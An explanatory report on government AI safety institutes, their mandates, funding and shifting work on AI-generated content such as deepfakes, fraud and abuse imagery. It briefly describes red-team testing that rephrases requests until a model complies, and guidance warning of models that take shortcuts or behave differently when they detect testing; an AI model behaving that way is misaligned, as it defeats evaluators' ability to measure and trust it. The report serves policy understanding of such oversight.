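# AI safety institutes and the risks of AI-generated content: scope, mandates and limits

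## What AI safety institutes are and where generated content does harm

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed the risks of AI-generated content first among the meeting's three topics.

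Fraud, sexual abuse imagery and false news existed before generative AI, and most countries already had police forces and regulators to deal with them. Those authorities can compel people and companies to act, but most AI safety institutes cannot. How much an institute can contribute depends on how much of the path from model to victim its work covers, and on who handles the rest.

### The first institutes

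*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The US institute began inside NIST, and Japan set up a third in February 2024.

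Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All were technical bodies inside government that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Other members of the Network fit that description less closely. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and the European Union takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces law. Resources also vary considerably. The US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024, while the AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

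The American institute has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The institute now appears as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 still uses the initials CAISI.

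Whatever they are called, AI safety institutes mainly evaluate AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures built into a model or service to stop it producing harmful output. Testers might ask a model for help with a cyberattack, record whether it refuses, and, if it does, rephrase the request until it complies. Institutes also do research, draft guidance and technical standards that companies may adopt, and exchange results with their counterparts abroad.

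### How an institute differs from a regulator

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. British ministers ruled out this role for the new institute from the start, writing in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it "is not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations would improve the government's understanding of a system, but would not give it a pass or fail or declare it safe.

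In practice, a developer lets AISI test a model before launch, AISI reports what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI still has no legal power to compel access to models and relies on the goodwill of the leading companies.

Araujo and colleagues argue that an institute without powers avoids much of the procedure and political quarrelling that powers bring, so it can stay small and move quickly. It may also get some leverage from being part of the state, because companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily risk stronger enforcement later. But an institute that needs a company's permission to do its job has an obvious motive to stay on good terms with that company, and critics of the first wave of institutes worried about their impartiality. The British government now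 wants firmer powers, and in October 2026 it tabled a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause is not yet law.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the Network's clear exception because it helps enforce the EU's AI Act as well as doing much of an institute's work. It can therefore request information from the companies that provide models and impose sanctions on them. Elsewhere, such powers mostly belong to authorities that each cover one subject. In Britain, Ofcom covers media and online services, the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition. The four coordinate their work on digital services, including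 AI, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*.

A body's mandate consists of its assigned tasks, the subjects they cover and the powers that come with them. The name over the door is a poor guide to any of this, as the AI Office shows. Five questions get at it more directly:

1. What is the body's legal basis? It may rest on a statute, a ministerial decision or an executive order.
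2. Which subjects does it cover?
3. Whom can it address? Some bodies deal only with model developers, others with online platforms, banks or individual suspects.
4. What can it compel them to do?
5. What does it produce? The answer might be test results, guidance, binding orders, fines or criminal cases.

Ministers created AISI through a policy decision set out in a paper presented to Parliament. Its research covers subjects including cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards and the ways AI might influence people's views. It deals chiefly with companies that build the most advanced models, but it cannot compel them to do anything. It produces test results, research and free software for running evaluations, and it funds outside researchers through grants. A media regulator, by contrast, would have a basis in statute, a class of services to supervise and the power to fine.

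### What generated content is and how it harms

Generated content, which official documents also call synthetic content, is text, images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) uses a definition from a US executive order that covers material significantly altered or generated by any kind of algorithm. The guidance concentrates on AI changes that affect how people interpret the result. For example, using AI to put another person's face in a holiday photograph changes what viewers learn from it, but using AI to brighten the photograph does not.

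Much generated content does no harm. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which does not bind the Network's members, distinguishes three kinds of harm done by the rest.

Some content is harmful in itself. The agenda's examples are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery, which is real or generated intimate images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Suppose a pupil uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude picture and passes it around. The classmate suffers even if everyone who sees the picture knows it is fake, so a "made with AI" label would do very little to reduce the harm.

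Fraud and impersonation work differently because they cause harm through deception. In a typical case, a video shows a famous investor recommending a scheme they have never heard of. Even if nearly everyone who sees the video disbelieves it, it can ruin a viewer who sends money. NIST warns that generated faces and voices may also fool systems that check a customer's identity.

The third harm is loss of trust in information. Realistic footage of an explosion that never happened might mislead people briefly. A longer-lasting effect could be that people who have seen enough fakes stop believing genuine footage, which would make it easier for anyone filmed doing something wrong to deny it. This harm has the least evidence behind it, and the Network's own agenda states that researchers have very little understanding of how generated content is affecting public trust.

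One item can cause more than one of these harms. A fake intimate video of a politician injures the person shown and may also mislead voters. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. For content that is harmful in itself, the agenda's first remedy is safeguards that stop a model from producing it. For content that does harm because people cannot tell whether it is real or generated, the remedy is techniques that reveal where it came from. One such technique is provenance data, a record of the content's origin and later changes that is attached to or embedded in it. Another is a watermark, a signal embedded in the content that a matching detector can read. According to the agenda, no single technique yet protects reliably against unidentified generated content.

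### From model to harm in five steps

NIST tracks generated content through three stages: creation, publication and consumption. The Network's agenda starts earlier, with the model's training and deployment. Together, the two accounts give a chain of five steps, with different people in charge at each. The right-hand column below describes the usual position, but national laws vary.

| Step | What happens | Who can usually act |
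|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the model | A developer selects data and trains the model | Institutes, through research and advice; in the EU, the AI Office, where the AI Act applies |
| 2. Releasing the model | The developer offers it as a service or publishes it for others to run | Institutes, by testing it with the developer's agreement; in the EU, the AI Office, where the AI Act applies |
| 3. Making the content | A user generates an image, text or recording, or alters an existing one | Regulators with authority over the service; police, where making the content is a crime |
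| 4. Spreading the content | Users and publishers post, send or broadcast it | Online safety, media and privacy regulators; police, where sharing it is a crime |
| 5. Injuring someone | A person loses money, privacy, safety or reputation, or the public is misled | Police and courts; financial regulators in cases of fraud |

Institutes do most of their work at the first two steps, where repairing one safeguard can block a great many harmful requests. At that point, nobody yet knows which image or recording will hurt whom. Police and regulators at the later steps have a specific picture, account or payment to act on, but by then the content exists and may have spread.

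Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and modify a copy. No company then stands between the user and the output at step 3, and the safeguards that testers examined at step 2 may be gone. The Network's agenda cites initial research in which even small and seemingly harmless rounds of further training eroded safeguards.

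The five steps are not always distinct. With CSAM, making the image is itself a wrong, even if the maker never shares it. Loss of trust, by contrast, is spread so thinly across the public that there may be no victim to make a complaint and no payment to trace.

### One cloned voice, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a man answers the phone and hears a computer-generated imitation of his daughter's voice. It says she has had an accident abroad and the hospital wants £3,000 before it will treat her. He transfers the money at once, unaware that his daughter is at work and knows nothing about the call.

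A company might train a speech model that can copy a voice from a short recording. An AI safety institute could advise the company to require proof of the speaker's consent, but the company could ignore that advice.

If a company gives an institute access to a model before release, testers may find that the model will clone any voice a user uploads, and they can report this to the company and to their government. Unless a law applies to the model or the service, the company still decides whether to launch it.

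A criminal can clone a daughter's voice from a video she posted and type the words for it to speak. Her recorded voice may count as personal data, which could give a privacy regulator grounds to question the company that processed it. That inquiry would take far longer than the fraud, and there would be no cloning service to question if the criminal ran an open-weight model on a home computer.

Spreading the content takes a single phone call. No platform hosts the recording, so an online safety regulator cannot order a website to remove it. A watermark in the audio would not help the father either, because he can only listen to the call. NIST points out that a hidden watermark is useful only where a detector can find it.

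At the payment stage, the bank might delay a large transfer to an unfamiliar account, and a financial regulator may have rules on when it should. Police can try to trace the money afterwards. Neither the bank nor the police need to know how the criminal produced the voice to do this, and to the bank the transfer looks much like any other that a customer has been tricked into making.

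## How the institutes' network took up generated content

The Network's interest in generated content began with the US AI Safety Institute. In October 2024, a month before the ten members met, the institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* described the subject as a priority and called on public and private funders to pay for research on it. The appeal covered sexual abuse imagery, fraud and impersonation, as well as breaches of copyright and the effects of using generative AI in education, counselling and caregiving.

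In July 2026 the same ten members published their first joint guidance on how to test AI models. It does not mention generated content.

### What the members agreed in San Francisco

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the founding meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the American institute became the Network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet for the launch lists generated content as one of three topics, along with testing foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses) and assessing the risks of advanced AI.

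The members announced work on all three topics. On risk assessment, they issued a joint statement listing six qualities an assessment should have, including that others can reproduce it. On testing, American, British and Singaporean experts had run a joint trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. On generated content, the members outlined a joint research agenda and announced more than $11 million in pledges to fund the work. The American institute also released the final version of its technical guidance on generated content.

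All ten members adopted a cautiously worded mission statement. They describe the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They "aim to facilitate" a shared technical understanding of risks and remedies, and "intend to encourage" a common approach to safety. Their four areas of collaboration are research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Generated content is not a separate area, although research on it would fit under the first.

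The members agreed to cooperate "in line with our mandates", so joining gave no institute powers beyond those its own government had granted. Institutes that could only advise companies were still limited to advice after the meeting, and the AI Office's legal powers did not extend to other members.

American officials also wanted the members to agree on principles for reducing the risks of generated content, covering matters such as security, privacy and accessibility. They hoped to present these at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but no such principles seem to have appeared. Slides by Korea's AI safety institute list generated content as the first of the Network's three tracks, but record that the chair was undecided from the Paris summit until July.

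### Who pledged the $11 million

Six donors stood behind the figure that NIST announced.

| Donor | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million for one fiscal year | Safe and responsible AI in partner countries, including research on generated content |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Scholarship in line with the research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years ($7.2 million) | Detecting, preventing and reducing the risks of generated content |
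| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | A$2.2 million a year (about $1.42 million) | Identifying and reducing the risks of generated content |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards against risks to security and public safety from what models produce |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 for 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

NIST did not show how it reached its total of "more than $11 million", but the figure fits only if it includes a single year of Korean funding. One year each from Korea and Australia, added to the other four pledges, makes $11.27 million. Including all four Korean years brings the sum to $16.67 million, well above NIST's figure. Australia's pledge had no end date, so its full value is unknown.

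The headline also overstates how much of the money was for research on generated content. USAID could spend its $3.8 million on many kinds of AI work abroad, including research on generated content. The AI Safety Fund's pledge was worded broadly enough to cover a study of chatbots that help with cyberattacks. Excluding those two pledges leaves about $6.5 million in the first year for research specifically on generated content.

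### What became of the money

The Biden administration made the USAID pledge two months before it left office, for a fiscal year that ran until September 2025. The Trump administration then "effectively dismantled" the agency, according to WHYY's *Penn researchers worked on USAID contracts for years*, and was cutting 92% of its awards, according to Bridge Michigan. Neither report concerns the AI money, and there seems to be no public account of whether USAID paid out any of the $3.8 million. Payment was unlikely, because a programme announced in November would have had very little time to sign contracts, and most of the agency's existing contracts were about to end.

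The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations finance, invited research proposals in December 2024 under the title *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*. Four of the five research headings concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The fifth is the authentication of synthetic media. Under it, applicants could propose ways to test whether watermarks, signed records of origin and digital fingerprints withstand deliberate attempts to remove or forge them.

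The scoring rules were a poor fit for that last heading. Reviewers were to judge a project's likely impact by how much it would improve the security of interactions with AI agents and the evaluation of those agents' safety, so a team with an excellent plan for attacking watermarks would have struggled to score well on impact.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed a year later. The forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had by then taken over the fund because the previous manager was closing down. The announcement named 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received over $5 million in total. It lists generated content as a subject of the earlier calls, but none of the 11 project titles mention it. Most of the titles concern biological threats, cybersecurity or agents.

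Judging by the titles, which can leave out a lot, none of the listed projects looks like the research on authenticating media that the call had invited. One project, on the gap between safety measures and adversaries in language models, may well involve safeguards. The fund had worded its pledge so loosely that it could perhaps count this project towards the $1 million.

Australian and Korean researchers kept working on deepfakes, realistic fakes of people's faces or voices. In March 2025, CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* described a joint study with a Korean university in which none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. AI Singapore's *AI for Deepfake Detection* invited proposals for better detectors under a joint scheme with a Korean research funder. Loh's *SMU and South Korea to create seminal AI deepfake detection tool*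 later reported that a team in Singapore had won a grant to build a multilingual detector.

None of this work is visibly linked to the pledges. Korea had promised to spend its money through its safety institute's own programme, and a CSIRO study that came out four months after the San Francisco meeting had probably started before the meeting. There is no public record of what happened to the Knight and Omidyar money after it was announced.

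### The research agenda of July 2025

The full research agenda came out on 14 July 2025, with Australia and Canada as joint leaders. The members meant it to guide their own future cooperation and to attract outside researchers and funders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes organised it around four questions, which in plainer words are:

1. How can researchers evaluate and improve the safeguards built into AI models and systems?
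2. How can they evaluate existing techniques for showing where content came from?
3. How is generated content spreading, what is it doing to public trust, and how do people use those techniques in practice?
4. What new approaches could make the techniques work better?

The members were uneasy that well-resourced companies do much of the work on stopping models from producing intimate images, and they wanted independent academics to do more of it. They suggested studying methods such as "concept erasing", in which researchers train a model further so that it stops producing a chosen kind of output, in this case sexual content, without making its other output worse.

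They also worried about models that accept pictures and text together, because two harmless inputs can add up to a harmful request. For example, a bank's logo and a request for a letter reminding customers to confirm their details are each harmless, but together they make a convincing fraud. A safeguard that inspects each input separately could miss it.

The question about existing techniques is partly about security. Someone might attach a false record of origin to a picture, or lose a true one through ordinary editing. Making a watermark harder to remove improves security but weakens privacy, because others can more easily use the watermark to track a person's pictures across the internet without consent. The members wanted common tests to measure such trade-offs on material similar to what people see online.

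The third question is mostly one for social science. It includes whether people notice a label saying that AI made a picture, and what they conclude from it. It also includes how much AI editing turns a real photograph into a generated one, and whether someone could use the labels to discredit genuine footage. The members also wanted evidence from less wealthy countries, where the same labels might widen inequalities.

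The new approaches they suggested include text watermarks that survive translation and detectors that do not wrongly flag essays by second-language writers. They also proposed studying how fact-checkers and journalists use detection tools, since a result such as "73% likely to be AI-generated" is hard to act on without some idea of where the number came from.

The agenda contains 15 possible research topics. Only three are about preventing a model from producing harmful content, while the other twelve concern the spread and effects of generated content, or ways to trace, label and detect it. This split is lopsided, given that the members' first category of harm is sexual imagery, where a label does little for the victim. Fraud has no topic to itself, although the members named it as one of the main harms.

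The range of topics was already narrower than in the American appeal of October 2024. Copyright was no longer among the main harms, and the effects of generative AI on education, counselling and care had been dropped. The remaining topics suited technical institutes better. But the members acknowledged that effective watermarks depend on "policy levers" as well as good detectors, and most institutes have no such levers.

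The agenda is not binding. Members decide independently what to work on, and the supporters agreed only to use it "as a reference" when planning, so a member can support it without doing any work on generated content. It does not rank the 15 topics, assign them to particular institutes or set deadlines.

### The missing supporter

Nine members signed the agenda: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign, although it had brought the subject to the Network and chaired its first meeting.

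The agenda gives no reason for this, and American officials do not appear to have given one publicly. American representatives attended the Network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so absence does not explain it. The department does not list Kenya among the attendees, yet Kenya supported the agenda.

Another joint project that year also named no American participant. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages and names the same nine members as participants. The United States still stayed in the Network and hosted its next meeting at the end of 2025.

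### A new name and a narrower subject

That meeting took place in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes a draft document that attributed the change to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities.

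The UK government explained the new name a day later in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Ministers and officials presented the name as a sign of the members' commitment to the science of measuring and evaluating AI, which had to keep up with the technology. Britain became Network Coordinator and would help shape that work. The document does not mention generated content, either as work that would continue or as work the members had decided to stop.

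The announcement also describes the Network's founding purpose more narrowly, as building shared scientific understanding and recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. This covers one topic from San Francisco and part of another, but does not show that the hosts had put generated content first.

American officials used similar language in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They described the Network as concerned with the science of AI evaluation, and said their own goals in it were to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. They did not mention generated content either.

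The members drew up a list of agreed points about method from the San Diego discussions, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight of them. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should also check performance in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

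The participants could not settle five questions. The one that matters for generated content is whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Without one, a test of a voice generator may produce only a score for how natural the voice sounds. A risk model would require the evaluator to consider how someone could use that voice in a phone call to trick a person into making a bank transfer.

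### The guidance of July 2026

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document at the same time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on both. Three institutes also published their own essays. Singapore's discussed how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, Canada's considered which results evaluators should share, and France's gave advice on what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

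The main document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for outside evaluators who test models on behalf of businesses and governments. In an automated evaluation, a language model answers a set of questions and a program, often another language model, grades the answers.

Much of the advice is about avoiding misleading scores. Evaluators should try out their prompts on one set of questions and reserve another for the final result, because tuning the test on the final questions can make the model look better than it is. They should check a sample of the automatic grader's marks against human judgements and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off. They should also watch for models that find a shortcut to the answer or behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

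This could help someone studying generated text, but the document excludes the tests that would be most useful. For example, an evaluator could check whether a chatbot will write a fake letter from a bank by asking it repeatedly and counting the refusals. This is a safeguard test, and the members left those out even when they can be automated. They also excluded propensity evaluations, which would measure how readily the chatbot deceives people in ordinary use, and human uplift studies, which would measure whether it makes a fraudster more effective than an internet search does.

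The document also covers only language models. Many tools that make fake photographs or clone voices use other kinds of models, so evaluators of those tools would have to adapt the advice themselves.

The document does not single out generated content for exclusion. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and they left room to cover other kinds of evaluation in later publications. The document also largely leaves out AI agents. The members have announced that agents will be a particular focus of their next round of guidance, but they have announced nothing about generated content.

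### Dropped, narrowed or dormant

The Network's new name, the official descriptions of its purpose and the work it published in 2026 suggest that it may have dropped generated content. The shared principles never appeared, and the next priority is agents. However, no member has said the work is over, and no government seems to have withdrawn support for the agenda.

Two of the agenda's four questions are about how to evaluate safeguards and techniques for tracing content. Both would fit the network's new name, but the members have not taken up either question together. Their one piece of joint guidance excludes safeguard tests and does not discuss watermarks or provenance data. This counts against the kinder interpretation that the members narrowed the goal to the part that suits an evaluation network.

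Under the testing topic, the members had completed three joint exercises by July 2025, and half of the third dealt with leaks of sensitive information and fraud by AI agents. Those risks are close to the agenda's subject, but the exercise's purpose was to improve the evaluation of agents. The Network has published no joint test of an image generator, a cloned voice or a watermark.

The Network's joint work on generated content since July 2025 is best described as dormant. The agenda still exists, and its supporters could return to it at any time. A joint test of safeguards against intimate imagery, or guidance on refusal tests, would be good evidence that they had done so.

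Meanwhile, one member, the Canadian institute, is funding through its research programme a project called Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content. Brooks reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the award is $700,000 over two years, for open-source tools to help courts deal with generated evidence.

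## How the British and American mandates narrowed

Within seven months of the San Francisco meeting, the British and American governments had each renamed their institute and changed the subjects it covered. AISI continued to work on fraud and child sexual abuse but dropped bias and freedom of speech. In the United States, AI-generated content had been a stated priority, but CAISI's list of tasks does not include it.

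Neither institute had any powers to lose when its mandate narrowed. The table lists the answers to the five questions about a mandate for each institute, before and after it was renamed.

| Question | AISI until February 2025 | AISI since then | US institute until June 2025 | CAISI since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Ministerial decision | Commerce Department decision, following a 2023 executive order | Commerce Department decision, with further tasks from the 2025 AI Action Plan |
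| Subjects | Misuse of AI, social harms, AI acting beyond human control | Security and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse; AI acting beyond human control | AI safety, with generated content as a priority | National security, foreign AI systems, American competitiveness |
| Whom it deals with | Leading developers | Developers anywhere, and the Home Office on crime | Developers, researchers and funders | Developers, outside evaluators and federal security agencies |
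| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What it produces | Tests, research, advice | Tests, research, advice | Tests, guidance, appeals for research | Tests and voluntary guidance, with limits on publication since June 2026 |

### What AISI kept and what it dropped

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

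He added that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" because his department was dealing with those matters elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination in AI, and the department's work on "AI assurance", which aims to help organisations adopt the technology safely. Bias was therefore covered elsewhere, at least on paper, but neither programme has any obvious connection with freedom of speech.

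In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) drew the line slightly differently, saying that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This position is easier to defend, because a government laboratory that graded chatbots on their opinions would soon be accused of censorship, and it would still need the goodwill of the companies it was grading.

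Kyle did not mention misinformation in either document. When AISI began in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Bias is now explicitly excluded, but nobody has said whether misinformation is still included or, if not, which other part of the department should handle it. AISI still studies the related subject of how AI might influence people's views, but it has no clear instruction to work on the slower harm of people ceasing to trust genuine footage.

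### The criminal misuse team

With the renaming, AISI also gained a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would research "a range of crime and security issues". The announcement describes only one of these in any detail, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The team was to look for ways to stop abusers using the technology, in support of a plan to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for making such images.

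For generated content, the partnership may matter more than the new name. The criminal misuse team cannot search a computer or order a website to remove anything. But if it finds that abusers are using software whose makers will never cooperate, it can tell a ministry that can seek new legislation and involve the police.

Kyle also lists fraud in his letter, but the announcement contains no comparable plan for it. Neither document mentions intimate images of adults. Kyle introduced his list of crimes with "such as", so the team could take up others, but it has been told much more clearly to work on harm to some victims of generated content than to others.

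### Objections to the new remit

Two organisations that work on the social effects of technology objected within days. One, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that AISI's remit no longer covered bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, complained in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that ministers had promised to tackle a range of social harms through AISI and might now have no plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

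Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. He argued that if the government stopped examining companies' training data, it would hand decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. His point applies to generated content as well as to bias. Whether an image model can draw a realistic naked body depends partly on which pictures its developer trained it on, and an outsider who cannot ask about the data can only test the finished model.

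In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, a department spokesperson replied that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute" and that the announcement only made this explicit. Kyle had also said that the work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start.

These statements may well be accurate about how AISI's staff spent their time, but they are hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the institute's purpose. They also don't answer Birtwistle's question about who would do the work instead. The spokesperson came closest to answering it by saying that the government would support "market innovation and regulators". This is regulation at the point of use, in which each sector's regulator oversees the AI used in that sector. It could work for a biased recruitment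 tool, where the employer and the applicant are easy to identify. It is less promising for false pictures that spread across several platforms, where any deception is brief and has no particular victim.

### Testing by invitation

Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone, including AISI, can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private. Testers can use the public version as customers do, but they need the company's help to get access before launch.

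In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-release testing would affect the risk to the public. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, did not give an assessment. He replied that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", and that it had tested more than 30 since November 2023. That is a respectable number for a body that cannot require developers to give it access. But the developers helped choose which models were tested, and a company whose main product is an undressing app is unlikely to volunteer.

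### How the American task disappeared

The US institute's work on generated content began with an order from President Biden. In October 2023 he told the Commerce Secretary to report on ways to trace, label and detect such content, and on ways to stop generative AI from producing CSAM or intimate images of real people. This led to NIST's guidance on synthetic content. When the US AI Safety Institute called for research a year later, it said it was especially interested in the risks that the guidance describes.

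President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute remained, but the instruction behind its work on generated content was no longer in force. Three days later Trump signed a new order giving his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. The text of that order appears in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

The institute got its new remit before the plan was ready. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks:

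- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.
- Compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
- Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.
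- Coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI's mandate does not mention fraud, CSAM, intimate imagery, watermarks or provenance data. Its national security tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Fraud with cloned voices is at least as demonstrable as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, since criminals already commit it. It is not on the list because the risks must also be to national security.

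Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was largely right about testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which continued and later expanded. Carvao's description fits generated content better, because the subject had been a priority eight months earlier and was no longer one.

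The centre's change of name in September 2026 did not bring it back. NIST's current list of tasks for the centre is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The content-related tasks that survived

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions across the government and names NIST in over 25 of them. NIST (2026) set out its response in a presentation to its advisers in March 2026. Between them, the plan, the June statement and the presentation contain four tasks that concern what AI systems generate:

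- CAISI looks for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.
- CAISI tests Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.
- NIST is developing a voluntary benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes, intended for forensic examiners and the courts.
- NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate unit from CAISI, runs evaluations of generated text, images, video, code and deepfakes.

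So the American government kept some of its work on the subject, moving the technical work on deepfakes to other parts of NIST and leaving CAISI with the political content of foreign models. This division makes some sense, as the laboratory's staff don't need access to unreleased models to study whether a detector works. But the laboratory can only examine content that already exists. CAISI is the body that could check a safeguard before a model goes on sale, because it has the relationships with developers.

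None of the four covers preventing models from producing sexual images, although Biden's order had asked for that as well as for work on detection. The plan also recommends removing the word "misinformation" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to decide which risks to look for. As of March 2026, the revised version had not appeared.

CAISI's testing has followed its list closely. NIST's presentation describes tests of general ability in programming, reasoning and mathematics, of what models can contribute to cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and of whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, as well as rapid reviews of Chinese models. It does not mention image generators. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026), the first benchmark from a CAISI partnership helps agencies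 judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

CAISI's choice of partners also pushes it towards national security. It chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members in March 2026 were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which would deal with many cases of fraud, were not members. AISI's criminal misuse team, by contrast, starts with the problems of the ministry responsible for policing.

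### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had made similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which a spokesperson said were still running in a revised form (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

An agreement of this kind gives CAISI access that ordinary customers lack. Testers see models early and share their results with the company in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers may "jailbreak" the model, or get it to do something its safeguards should prevent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can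 do at its worst without refusals interfering. The agreements also allow testing on classified premises, and staff from other agencies may take part.

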